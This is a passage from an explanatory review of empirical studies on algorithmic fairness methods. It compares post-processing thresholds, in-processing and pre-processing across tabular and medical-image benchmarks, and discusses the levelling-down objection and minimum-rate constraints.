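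Their comparison left out post-processing, as Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, point out. Other papers did include it, but often in a way that put it at a disadvantage. Cruz and Hardt identify two common mistakes, which this invented example illustrates:

| Model and fix | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, thresholds set for exact equality | 77% | 0 points |
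| Random forest, thresholds set for a 5-point gap | 79% | 5 points |
| Boosted trees, trained with a fairness constraint | 80% | 5 points |
| The same boosted trees' scores, thresholds set for a 5-point gap | 80% | 5 points |

The constrained boosted trees are three points more accurate than the random forest at exact equality. Two of those points come from tolerating a 5-point gap, which thresholds can also do. The other comes from using boosted trees, which predict better than a random forest here. It would therefore be wrong to credit the difference to fairness training.

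The tolerances differed because exact equality is easy to compute and was the only option popular software packages offered for post-processing, whereas in-processing methods naturally leave some gap. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

Uneven tuning can also distort comparisons. Every learning algorithm has settings, such as the number of trees, that can affect both accuracy and the gap even when nobody is aiming for fairness. A researcher who tunes the new method carefully but runs the old one only once will probably find an improvement. Cruz and Hardt note that reviews of other fields, including recommender systems and information retrieval, found that weak baselines had exaggerated progress there too.

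### Unprocessing

It is difficult to compare post-processing and in-processing on the same base model. In-processing builds the fairness constraint into the model, so there is no unconstrained version to which post-processing can apply thresholds. If researchers train an unconstrained model separately, they are again comparing methods with different base models.

Cruz and Hardt solve this with what they call *unprocessing*. They take the scores of a fairness-trained model and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This roughly recovers an unconstrained model from the fair one. They can then apply ordinary post-processing to the same scores and see whether it does as well as the original fairness-training method.

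Unprocessing should hardly change an ordinary model, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that a score is calibrated within groups, a false alarm costs c₁ and a missed case costs c₀. Flagging a person whose risk is t costs (1 − t) × c₁ on average, and not flagging that person costs t × c₀. The two are equal at:

t = c₁ / (c₁ + c₀)

The best threshold is the same for every group, because the formula for it doesn't depend on the group. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated within groups, so unprocessing, which chooses the most accurate threshold for each group, changes an ordinary model little but a fairness-trained model a lot. On a census income task, fairness-trained and ordinary models had very different accuracies and gaps between groups before unprocessing, and clearly overlapped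 afterwards.

In their main experiment, Cruz and Hardt combined four ordinary learning algorithms (gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression) with five fairness methods. Two were pre-processing methods. One learns a representation that hides group membership, and the other removes correlations between group membership and the other features. Three were in-processing methods: two versions of the reductions approach, and FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted trees. Some methods work with only some algorithms, so there were 20 options in total, including the four algorithms on their own.

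They trained 50 models for each pairing, all with different randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per scenario. There were 11 scenarios, and so 11,000 models. Ten scenarios came from five US census datasets, each tested once with four racial groups and once with two. The last came from a survey of medical care. The six datasets ranged from 49,000 to 2.3 million rows. In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt did the following:

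1. Unprocess all 1,000 models, using validation data.
2. Pick the model that is now the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Set group thresholds on that one model's scores for every permitted gap from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on fresh test data.

In all 11 scenarios, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of every other model at every gap size, to within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. The pre-processing methods did worst, and the method that hides the group in a learned representation shrank the gap only with a large loss of accuracy. The main reductions method was among the best of the other methods but took about ten times as long to train as plain boosted trees. Finding the thresholds usually takes a few seconds once the model has produced its scores.

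Fairness training can still be useful. In the four-group tests, fairness methods produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census datasets. Correlation removal did best at predicting commuting time and employment, and a version of the reductions approach did best at predicting changes of address. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have benefited from extra computing time, or that the constraint may have helped the model generalise. In either case, a sensible procedure is to take the most accurate score from any model, including fairness-trained ones, and then choose the gap by setting thresholds on that score.

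The result fits the theorem that post-processing is optimal when scores are close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt suspect that boosted trees produce such scores on large tables, which would explain why the failures that Woodworth and colleagues constructed never appeared. The evidence is weaker for small datasets. The medical survey was by far the smallest, and its confidence intervals were wide, so a tie there is little evidence that the methods perform equally well. The experiment also covers only equalized odds.

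### The best fix still has a cost

Thresholds matched or beat every other method in the experiment, but they still trade accuracy for smaller gaps. On the census income dataset, the most accurate model had an equalized-odds gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups, and 16 points when Cruz and Hardt included only White and Black people. Thresholds can shrink these gaps, but each tighter limit on the gap rules out some of the more accurate options.

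The last few points of a gap in error rates between groups can be the hardest to remove, because exact equality may require making some decisions at random. In one of Cruz and Hardt's illustrations, allowing a 5-point difference removed the need for random decisions and put every group back on its own ROC curve. A small remaining gap may then be better for everyone than none, although whether 5 points is small depends on what is being decided.

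### What the standard toolkits deliver

Cruz and Hardt tuned every method heavily and measured all of them against one criterion. Developers more often download a toolkit and use its default settings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested methods in a way closer to this practice in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They ran 17 methods, most of them from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, on eight tasks with seven kinds of model, and repeated each run 50 times. Only 12 of the methods were distinct, because several were versions of one method with different targets.

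The results were poor:

- Predictive performance fell significantly in 53 per cent of cases, averaged over 11 measures. Accuracy fell in 66 per cent.
- Fairness improved significantly in 46 per cent of cases, averaged over four measures. The figure was 59 per cent for differences in the rate of positive decisions, but only 24 per cent for differences in the overall error rate.
- In 25 per cent of cases, both fairness and performance got worse.

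No method was best in every case. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then tunes the model for accuracy and fairness together, gave the best trade-off most often, in 30 per cent of cases. Simple reweighting was the most dependable. In 77 per cent of cases it either improved both fairness and performance or gave a better trade-off than a crude baseline that replaces randomly chosen predictions with the more common answer. One version of a post-processing method that tries to preserve calibration achieved either result in only 13 per cent of cases.

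Part of this failure comes from the scoring, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues judged every method by every fairness measure, including ones it was never meant to improve. One method changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When they set it to equalise the rate of positive decisions across groups, it worsened both that measure and accuracy in only 1.3 per cent of runs. With the same setting, it worsened both accuracy and a measure that averages the group differences in true and false positive rates in 22.6 per cent of runs. The criteria conflict mathematically, so some failures were inevitable. A developer who knows which criterion matters can expect better odds than the overall results imply.

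Equalized-odds post-processing gave the best trade-off in just 4 per cent of the study's cases. This doesn't directly contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the study's toolkit uses a different version of the method. It flips some of the model's yes-or-no answers at random, as Hardt and colleagues proposed for models without scores, whereas Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on the scores. Random flipping ignores the scores, so it changes a near-certain answer as readily as a doubtful one. Post-processing therefore includes both a strong method and a weak one, and a developer whose model outputs scores has no good reason to use the weak one.

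Islam and colleagues, who compared 18 variants of 13 methods, reached a more favourable view of post-processing. It was generally the fastest approach, was the most robust to errors in the training data and was not sensitive to the choice of model. Pre-processing and in-processing often missed their fairness targets when the training data contained errors. The researchers' main criticism of post-processing was that it gave the user less control over the balance between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's program, which sets thresholds for any permitted gap, largely overcomes this limitation for equalized odds.

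Developers who can't use group membership when making decisions will find it more useful to know which in-processing method works best. Han and colleagues compared several in 45,079 runs on 14 tabular and image datasets, and later added a test on text. On tabular data, a penalty called HSIC gave the best balance between accuracy and demographic parity. HSIC measures any statistical dependence between the model's predictions and the group, including non-linear dependence that a simple correlation would miss. Its lead was smaller on images. For most methods, a heavier penalty reliably reduced the gap between groups, but the results of adversarial training showed no clear pattern, so turning up its fairness setting didn't dependably make the model fairer.

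Han and colleagues also checked whether models trained on the usual datasets show a stable fairness gap. They trained ordinary models on ten random splits of each dataset and recommended only four of the ten tabular datasets for fairness research. On German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, their equalized-odds measure for men and women averaged 14 points with a standard deviation of 12, so a method could appear to halve or double the gap by chance, depending on the split. On some census tasks, they found almost no gap between the groups they compared. Their findings weaken the toolkit study, because three of its eight tasks come from German Credit and a bank marketing dataset that Han and colleagues also advise against.

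### Who gains and who loses

A method can narrow the gap between groups by helping the worse-off group, hurting the better-off group or both, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal which. To find out, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked each group separately in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They applied eight methods to 32 combinations of task and model, repeating each 20 times. In these tasks, a positive prediction is the favourable one, such as good credit, and the "privileged" group is the one traditionally favoured in the data, such as men in the Adult dataset.

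Across the 256 tests, the share of the unprivileged group who received a favourable prediction rose significantly in 64 per cent and fell in 3 per cent. For the privileged group, it fell in 52 per cent and rose in 7 per cent. True positive rates followed the same pattern, rising for the unprivileged group in 55 per cent of tests and falling for the privileged group in 51 per cent. The average rates for four of the eight methods show the size of the changes:

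| Method | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged | False positive rate, privileged | False positive rate, unprivileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 70.4% | 60.5% | 33.4% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 64.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% |
| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 66.0% | 63.1% | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| FairSMOTE (adds synthetic examples) | 66.9% | 68.7% | 29.9% | 27.9% |

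Chen, Li and colleagues call this pattern *zero-sum* because one group gains while the other loses. They distinguish it from levelling down because the unprivileged group did gain, with more of its qualified members receiving the favourable prediction. The pattern also held when the researchers split people by two attributes at once, such as sex and race. The least favoured of the four resulting groups received favourable predictions more often in 57 of 84 tests and less often in four.

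"Zero-sum" is a loose description, though, because the gains and losses don't cancel. FairSMOTE raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate by about 8 points and lowered the privileged group's by about 3.5. Equalized-odds post-processing made the model worse at separating qualified from unqualified people in both groups. A simple measure of this ability, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, fell by about 3 points in each group, as one would expect from a method that flips answers at random.

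The true and false positive rates mostly moved together, rising for the unprivileged group and falling for the privileged one. A more lenient threshold for the first group and a stricter one for the second would have the same effect. Reweighting and synthetic examples alter the training data in complicated ways, but much of what they achieve looks like this change in thresholds. This fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that thresholds alone could match the more complicated methods.

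Whether a higher false positive rate helps the unprivileged group depends on the task. Chen, Li and colleagues treat it as a benefit because more people get the favourable outcome. An unqualified applicant who gets a loan may be glad of it, or may default and end up worse off. In the effusion example, where a positive prediction means disease, extra false positives lead to needless tests.

To spare the privileged group, Chen, Li and colleagues also tried applying MirrorFair, the newest of the eight methods, only to the unprivileged group, leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. Accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone, and the unprivileged group kept its gains. But this closed less of the gap in favourable predictions between the groups, which was significantly larger than under the full method in 16 of the 32 tests and smaller in only one.

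This approach also requires giving more people favourable outcomes. On average, it raised the overall share of people selected by 3.3 percentage points compared with no fix, while the full method raised it by 2.3 points. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, that would mean 330 more loans instead of 230. It can work only if the lender is able to make more loans.

### Training on privacy-protected synthetic data

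Some organisations that can't share real records release artificial ones instead. *Differential privacy* limits what such data can reveal about any individual by adding random noise. It guarantees that changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The noise often widens gaps between groups, because it more easily obscures patterns that only a few people share.

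In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight fairness methods on synthetic data of this kind. They used three real datasets and one simulated one, with 12 privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20, and tested every model on real people's data. The two in-processing methods, both versions of the reductions approach, kept accuracy close to that of a model with no fairness fix but closed only part of the gap. Post-processing was more robust, and two post-processing methods gave the best trade-offs overall, especially for differences in true positive rates and positive decisions. One was the random-flipping version of equalized odds that had performed so badly in the toolkit study. Reweighting also reduced gaps steadily, with some loss of accuracy.

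A likely reason is that the reductions approach measures the gap in its training data. If those data are synthetic, it equalises error rates across synthetic records, and the result may not carry over to real people. Post-processing had an advantage in the main tests because Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted it on real records they had set aside, which the noise doesn't protect. An organisation that has only the synthetic data can't do this, so post-processing may not work as well for it.

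### When closing a gap costs almost nothing

Most of these studies found that fairness costs some accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost in four tasks where an agency can help only a limited number of people or places:

| Task | What the model selects | Groups compared |
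|---|---|---|
| Preventing jail bookings in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people for mental-health outreach | White and non-White people |
| Finding serious housing violations in San Jose, California | Some of 4,500 properties for inspection | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| Preventing school dropout in El Salvador | 10,000 students for support | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
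| Helping classroom projects find donors through DonorsChoose, a US charity | 1,000 projects for advice | Poorer and less poor schools |

The first three grew out of work with the agencies. For the fourth, Rodolfa and colleagues imagined a programme and used public data. They measured the gap in *recall*, or the true positive rate, which is the share of people who need help who make the list. They measured performance by *precision*, the share of people on the list who need help.

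Without a fix, recall in the mental-health task was about 50 per cent higher for White people than for non-White people, and the disparity among students was larger. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall while keeping the list the same length. They chose the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to. The disparities shrank substantially in every task, and precision changed by less than one percentage point. A more complicated approach, which chose the best model for each group separately, did no better.

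The nature of these tasks probably explains much of the result. Suppose that 2,000 people will be booked into jail next year, half of them White, and that a county can contact 500. This invented example shows what happens when it equalises recall:

| | One threshold | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| White people reached, of 1,000 who will be booked | 150 | 124 |
| Non-White people reached, of 1,000 who will be booked | 100 | 124 |
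| Precision of the 500-person list | 50.0% | 49.6% |

The county replaces the 64 White people at the bottom of the list with the 64 non-White people who just missed it. Twenty-six of the people it removes would have been booked, and 24 of the people it adds will be. The list loses only two correct choices because people just above and just below the cut-off have similar risks.

The swap is small because the list is short compared with the need. Recall of 15 per cent is only 5 percentage points above recall of 10 per cent, although it is 50 per cent higher in relative terms. Many high-risk people are also just off the list. If the county could already reach 85 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other, the remaining cases would be scattered among people with low scores. Finding them would mean adding many people who didn't need help, and precision would fall much further.

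The choice of criterion also matters. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised only recall, so false positive rates could differ and nobody had to decide cases at random. Cruz and Hardt required both rates to match, usually across four groups, and measured accuracy over the whole population. Mistakes far from the cut-off lower overall accuracy but don't affect the precision of a short list.

Rodolfa and colleagues found no statistically significant change in precision in any task, but for some tasks they had only a few time periods to compare, so the tests could have missed a small loss. The results were also less steady for smaller groups. Hispanic people made up about 11 per cent of the mental-health data, and after the fix, the disparity between them and White people varied more from period to period than the disparity between Black and White people did.

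Some people lose out even when the loss of precision is negligible. When the number of places is fixed, every person the new thresholds add displaces someone else. In the invented example, the outreach team no longer calls 26 White people who will be booked into jail, and it now calls 24 non-White people who will be booked. An agency that wants to reach the second group without dropping the first has to pay for a longer list or find a model that ranks people better.

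## Experiments on medical and other images, and the objection to levelling down

When researchers applied fairness methods to medical scans, the gaps between groups often shrank because the predictions got worse for everyone. Finding disease in one patient doesn't require missing it in someone else, whereas a county with 500 outreach places can't add one person to a full list without removing another.

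### The chest X-ray study

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained networks on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 376,206 images from Boston. The networks learned to detect fractures, collapsed lungs or the absence of any problem, and the researchers compared patients by race, sex and age. They tested three kinds of approach:

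- **Simple baselines.** These were ERM, a separate model for each group, and "balanced ERM", which samples small groups more often so that every group counts equally in training.
- **Methods for equalized odds.** One used an adversary, two penalised differences between groups' scores, and one adjusted prices on constraints during training, much as the reductions approach does.
- **Methods for the worst-off group.** One was GroupDRO. The other two don't need group labels and instead give more weight to examples that the model gets wrong.

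No method significantly beat balanced empirical risk minimisation (ERM) for the worst-off group on any measure. The two methods that did not use group labels seemed to do worse and were poorly calibrated.

The equalized-odds methods also did little to close the gaps at first. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had chosen each method's settings for the highest worst-group AUROC, which favoured weak penalties. They then raised the penalty in three of the methods from zero, where all three are the same as balanced ERM. With a heavy penalty, the gaps between racial groups in true and false positive rates fell to about zero. But AUROC dropped and calibration worsened in every group, and no penalty made the network better for any of them.

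The study didn't test post-processing, which looks well suited to some of the gaps it found. When ordinary networks identified scans with no problem, their true and false positive rates differed between Black and White patients, but AUROC and calibration didn't differ significantly. Separate thresholds for each group could address such a gap, as in the effusion example. The heavy penalty instead closed it by damaging a ranking that already worked about equally well in both groups.

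Other gaps may come partly from the labels, which software had produced from radiology reports. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no problem, and the radiologist agreed with only 64 per cent of those labels. The radiologist read only the reports, so the check would have missed any mistakes in them. The labels' accuracy didn't differ significantly by race or sex, but it was lowest for patients over 80, the age group for which the networks also did worst. Older patients also tend to have several illnesses at once, which makes their scans harder to classify. The researchers concluded that not every gap needs correcting, and that developers should find out why a gap exists before they try to close it.

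### Faces and other medical images

The same thing happened with photographs of faces. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The networks had to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses. The researchers compared results for men and women, averaged over 13 attributes. The methods included oversampling, adversarial training, penalties, separate classifiers and synthetic images.

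Every existing method lowered accuracy for both men and women, usually more for the group that had been better off. All but one also lowered true positive rates, even though the gap in true positive rates was one of the main measures of success. Papers on these methods had typically reported overall accuracy and the size of the gap, which can't show that both groups did worse.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) made a much broader medical comparison, testing 11 algorithms, including ERM, on ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, and CT and MRI scans. Across more than 7,000 trained models, no fairness method did significantly better than ERM, either on data like the training data or on images from other sources.

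That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because half of the datasets had fewer than 600 scans, which makes a modest improvement hard to distinguish from chance. The results also depended substantially on how the researchers picked the final model from each method's training runs. Picking the run with the best overall performance can favour the largest group, while picking the run with the best worst-group AUROC favours the group on which the model performs worst. A paper that used the worst-group rule for its own method and the overall rule for ERM could report an improvement that came only from the difference in selection rules.

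### Testing for harm to any group

These studies are now several years old, and newer methods might do better. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested 13 methods on seven image datasets. Four datasets show people, two show skin conditions, and one shows birds against different backgrounds. The experiments took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The researchers call the benchmark NH-Fair, for "no harm", after its central requirement:

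average loss of the new model in group a ≤ average loss of ERM in group a, for every group a

In practice, they compared each group's accuracy, or its AUROC for the skin datasets. They first tuned ERM carefully, choosing the model that came closest to the best result seen for each group. For every other method, they looked through the settings for one that improved both groups on validation data. If there was none, they looked for one that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense, and otherwise took the one that did the least damage. They then checked the chosen models on test data. The results for eight of the methods, in number of datasets, were:

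| Method | Neither group harmed | Only better-off group harmed | Both harmed | Only worse-off group harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random image distortions) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL (learns similar representations across groups) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| LAFTR (adversary) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DFR (retrains the last layer) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
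| OxonFair (adjusts thresholds; six datasets) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg (penalty on the gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Only RandAugment met the requirement on all seven datasets. The other 12 methods met it in 22 of 83 tests and harmed both groups in 39. DFR appeared harmless on all seven datasets during validation but met the requirement on only two in the final test.

The requirement is strict, because even a tiny drop in one group's accuracy counts as harm. Some of the 39 failures are probably just random variation between training runs. Many of the methods were indistinguishable from one another in the researchers' significance tests. The results are therefore stronger evidence that most methods don't reliably beat a well-tuned ERM than that most methods do real damage.

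For gap penalties, though, the direction is consistent. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, the average accuracies were:

| | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.5% | 83.8% | 6.8 points |
| GapReg | 89.1% | 83.2% | 5.9 points |
| RandAugment | 90.7% | 83.9% | 6.8 points |

GapReg narrowed the gap by making about 15 more mistakes per 1,000 people in the better-off group and 6 more in the worse-off one. On a scale where 100 means perfect equalized odds, its score rose from 82 to 94. A developer who looked only at that score would consider the method a success.

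Near-perfect scores on equalized odds and demographic parity can be a warning sign, because a model that flags almost nobody would also get them. On a skin cancer dataset, another penalty method, MCDP, scored above 99 on both measures, but its AUROC for the worse-off group was 0.80, down from 0.85 under ERM.

### What ordinary augmentation achieves

RandAugment, which wasn't designed for fairness, applies random distortions to the images during training, such as rotations and changes in brightness, so that the network learns not to depend on irrelevant details. It is a form of pre-processing because it alters existing images and adds no new patients.

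RandAugment's largest gain for a worse-off group was on Fitzpatrick17k, a dataset of skin photographs, where that group's AUROC rose from 0.884 to 0.902. On several other datasets, the gain was a fraction of a percentage point. Tan and colleagues describe the method as consistently improving parity, but their averages don't support this for accuracy and AUROC. The gap between groups was wider than under ERM on five of the seven datasets, because the better-off group gained more. Equalized odds improved on four. RandAugment can therefore improve a model for everyone, but a developer who needs a smaller gap can't rely on it.

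Zietlow and colleagues had already found a similar result on CelebA, where an ordinary technique, RandAugment, provided most of the improvement. It raised worst-group accuracy from 89.2 to 90.2 per cent. Their own method, which generates new faces by blending existing ones inside an image generator, reached 89.6 per cent alone and 90.3 per cent when they combined it with RandAugment.

The specialised method did more when the researchers split people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute. They trained the model on up to 160,000 photographs and kept generating images for whichever group was doing worst. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22 to 12 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent. The fix helped the group with the least accurate results and made results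 somewhat worse for others, so levelling down is not inevitable with images.

### Larger models that also read text

Vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text, and can answer questions about a picture without training on the specific task. This broader training might be expected to close the gaps. Tan and colleagues tested several large models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

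The results depended on the task. Google's Gemma 3 identified the sex of people in photographs with 97 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.9 points between racial groups, better than ERM on both measures. When identifying wavy hair, none of the four models in the main comparison matched ERM's accuracy for the worse-off group. ERM had an advantage on this task because it had learned from CelebA's own labels what the dataset's annotators meant by "wavy".

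Larger versions of a model were not reliably fairer. Averaged over five datasets, the gap for the LLaVA models grew from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest, while worst-group accuracy barely changed. For Gemma 3, the gap fell from 10.5 points in the smallest version to 2.1 in the middle one, then rose to 3.2. Switching model families usually mattered more than choosing a larger version.

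Levelling down also occurs when such models write medical reports. *FairLLaVA* (2026) compared methods on a measure of the clinical accuracy of chest X-ray reports. An adversarial method scored 9.4, and the paper's own fairness method scored 34.3. Its own method narrowed the gaps while staying close to the best ordinary model. Several other models had small gaps because their reports were poor for everyone.

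### Why image and tabular studies disagree

Chen, Li and colleagues found that fairness methods usually helped the unprivileged group and hurt the privileged one on tabular data. Their results differ from those of the image studies partly because they mainly measured true positive rates and how many people received a favourable prediction, whereas the image studies mostly used accuracy or AUROC.

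The effusion example shows how much this matters. Lowering the threshold for Black patients finds 54 more effusions and raises 111 more false alarms:

| Measure for Black patients | Effect of the lower threshold |
|---|---|
| True positive rate | Rises by 6 points |
| Accuracy | Falls by 2 points |
| AUROC | Doesn't change |

The same decision therefore looks like a gain, a loss or no change, depending on the measure. A study that measures accuracy can report levelling down even when a group receives more of the diagnoses that matter most. For example, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that setting thresholds for equalized odds lowered performance by a similar amount in every subgroup.

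Measurement can't explain everything, so the kind of model must matter too. In the tabular study's averages, three of four methods raised the unprivileged group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate by 2 to 4 points, so they did more than make decisions more lenient. On CelebA, most methods lowered even the true positive rates.

Zietlow and colleagues explain this with the three sources of error: irreducible error, estimator bias and estimator variance. A simple model can't fit every group well, even on its training data, so irreducible error and bias make up most of its error. These errors appear during training, so a fairness penalty can shift the model towards the group it fits badly. That improves performance for one group and worsens it for the other, as the tabular studies found.

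A large image network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so it already satisfies equalized odds on them. Its errors appear only on new images. If each image has one fixed label, the gap between groups on those new images is roughly the difference between the groups' estimator variances.

If a model makes no errors on its training images, a fairness penalty computed only on those images has no errors to move between groups, and it doesn't measure errors on new images. The penalty can still shrink the gap on new images by disrupting training, because the groups' error rates converge as predictions become random or the same for everyone. RandAugment reduces variance directly, which would explain why it helped both groups.

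This account fits faces better than X-rays. A photograph usually shows whether someone is wearing glasses, but two patients with similar X-rays may have different diagnoses, so irreducible error can still contribute to the gap. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues also stopped training early to prevent overfitting, so their networks probably still made mistakes on the training scans. The penalties might have failed there for another reason, such as the conflict between calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ. The explanation also doesn't cover methods that use held-out data, such as group thresholds, because held-out data includes errors that a network makes on new images.

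### The argument against parity as the goal

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down comes from the goal these methods pursue, rather than from a technical failure that better methods will eventually fix. Russell also worked on the CelebA study.

They start from the fact that most fairness criteria require only that two numbers match. A model satisfies equal opportunity if its true positive rate is 90 per cent for both groups, but also if it is 10 per cent for both. Developers then pick the most accurate model among those with a small enough gap. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, since many of them are wrong anyway. Some of those decisions concern the better-off group, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's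 until they are equal.

Suppose a cancer screening model detects a smaller share of cancers in Black patients than in White patients. A developer can lower the threshold for Black patients until further false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, equal opportunity requires the model to flag fewer White patients. More of their cancers then go undetected, without any benefit to Black patients.

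Mittelstadt and colleagues call the underlying assumption "strict egalitarianism by default". A strict egalitarian values equality for its own sake and gives weight to nothing else. The levelling-down objection is that, on this view, if some people had public housing and others didn't, abolishing it would be an improvement in at least one respect. Few philosophers accept such a view in its pure form. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, while others give priority to the worst off or want everyone to have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that developers have adopted the strict view unintentionally because gaps are easier to measure than welfare.

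They also argue that taking something away can send a hostile message. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them instead. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1971, when neither Black nor White residents could use the pools. Black residents were no better off and had learned that the city would rather close the pools than integrate them. This comparison is less convincing than the argument about missed cancers. Jackson's motive was obvious, whereas patients rarely know that a developer has changed a threshold, and the paper offers no evidence of how they react when they find out.

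Mittelstadt and colleagues use "levelling down" broadly. When they ran two popular fairness toolkits on tabular data, the disadvantaged group's rates rose as the advantaged group's fell, the same transfer that Chen, Li and colleagues found. Mittelstadt and colleagues count this as levelling down if the disadvantaged group could have gained without the advantaged group losing. To show that this was possible, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women in the Adult income dataset to the level that ordinary demographic parity had given them, and left decisions about men unchanged.

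### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*. Instead of requiring equal rates, the developer sets a floor for every group and looks for the most accurate model that respects it:

maximise accuracy, subject to P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) ≥ r for every group a

The floor r can apply to the true positive rate, as here, or to another rate that matters, such as the share of people who get a loan. Lowering a better-off group's rate never helps a developer meet the floor. The method needs only a separate threshold for each group.

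This invented example compares the two approaches in cancer screening, with 1,000 cancers in each group:

| Rule | Cancers found, group 1 | Cancers found, group 2 | Follow-up scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 800 | 700 | 3,700 |
| Equal rates at 75% | 750 | 750 | 3,700 |
| Minimum rate of 75% | 800 | 750 | 3,950 |
| Minimum rate of 80% | 800 | 800 | 4,300 |

A minimum rate of 75 per cent finds 50 more cancers in group 1 than equal rates at 75 per cent, and just as many in group 2. It requires 250 more scans, most of them for people without cancer. A minimum of 80 per cent removes the gap but requires another 350 scans. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that levelling up usually reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does for the same size of gap.

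A floor on true positive rates isn't enough, because a model that flags every patient catches every cancer and so meets any floor. The objective must also count false alarms, either by including accuracy, as the formula does, or by capping them. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) say in *OxEnsemble* that the floor has to be chosen case by case, because it depends on how the clinic will use the model.

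Small groups make any floor harder to guarantee. Rystrøm and colleagues give a formula for the true positive rate that a developer should require on validation data to be reasonably sure of reaching a rate k on new patients:

required rate = k + z√(k(1 − k)(1/m + 1/n))

Here m and n are the numbers of sick patients in the validation data and among the new patients, and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. With 60 sick patients in each, a developer who wants to guarantee 70 per cent has to aim for 84 per cent. With 600 in each, 74 per cent is enough. The extra margin requires a lower threshold, so a small group gets more false alarms because there is less data about it.

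To use scarce data more efficiently, Rystrøm and colleagues trained 21 classifiers on different portions of the data, adjusted each to meet the floor on the portion it had not been trained on, and combined their predictions by majority vote. They scored each method by averaging its best accuracy at every floor from 50 to 100 per cent. On Fitzpatrick17k, their method scored 68 per cent, against 57 for an ordinary group of classifiers and 51 for ERM. On another skin dataset, it scored 71 per cent, against about 70 for ordinary groups of classifiers and 66 for ERM, so most of the gain over ERM on that dataset came from combining classifiers. Minimum rates are therefore workable on medical images, though the evidence so far comes from a few small datasets.

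### When equality may justify a loss

The best reply to the levelling-down objection is that many decisions distribute something scarce. Zong and colleagues give the example of intensive care beds, which are limited like the county's 500 outreach places. Helping the worse-off group then requires making the better-off group worse off, and comparing the groups' rates is a sensible way to check who gets the beds.

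Scarcity justifies a group's loss only if somebody else receives what that group gives up, and most fairness methods don't ensure this. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, an ordinary classifier has no information about how many places exist. It can equalise approval rates by rejecting more men without accepting more women. A developer can prevent this by fixing the total number of positive decisions. Doing so stopped levelling down in simulations of online advertising in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

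Another reply is that equality is valuable in itself, so a fair system may be worth some loss of accuracy. Someone who values both equality and welfare, without being a strict egalitarian, could accept a small loss to the better-off group in return for a much smaller gap. This position is reasonable for university admissions, for example, where an advantage for one group affects how others can compete. It is harder to defend in cancer screening, where the loss means missed cancers. It is harder still when the worse-off group also loses, as with the gap penalty on CelebA, because equality was meant to help that group.

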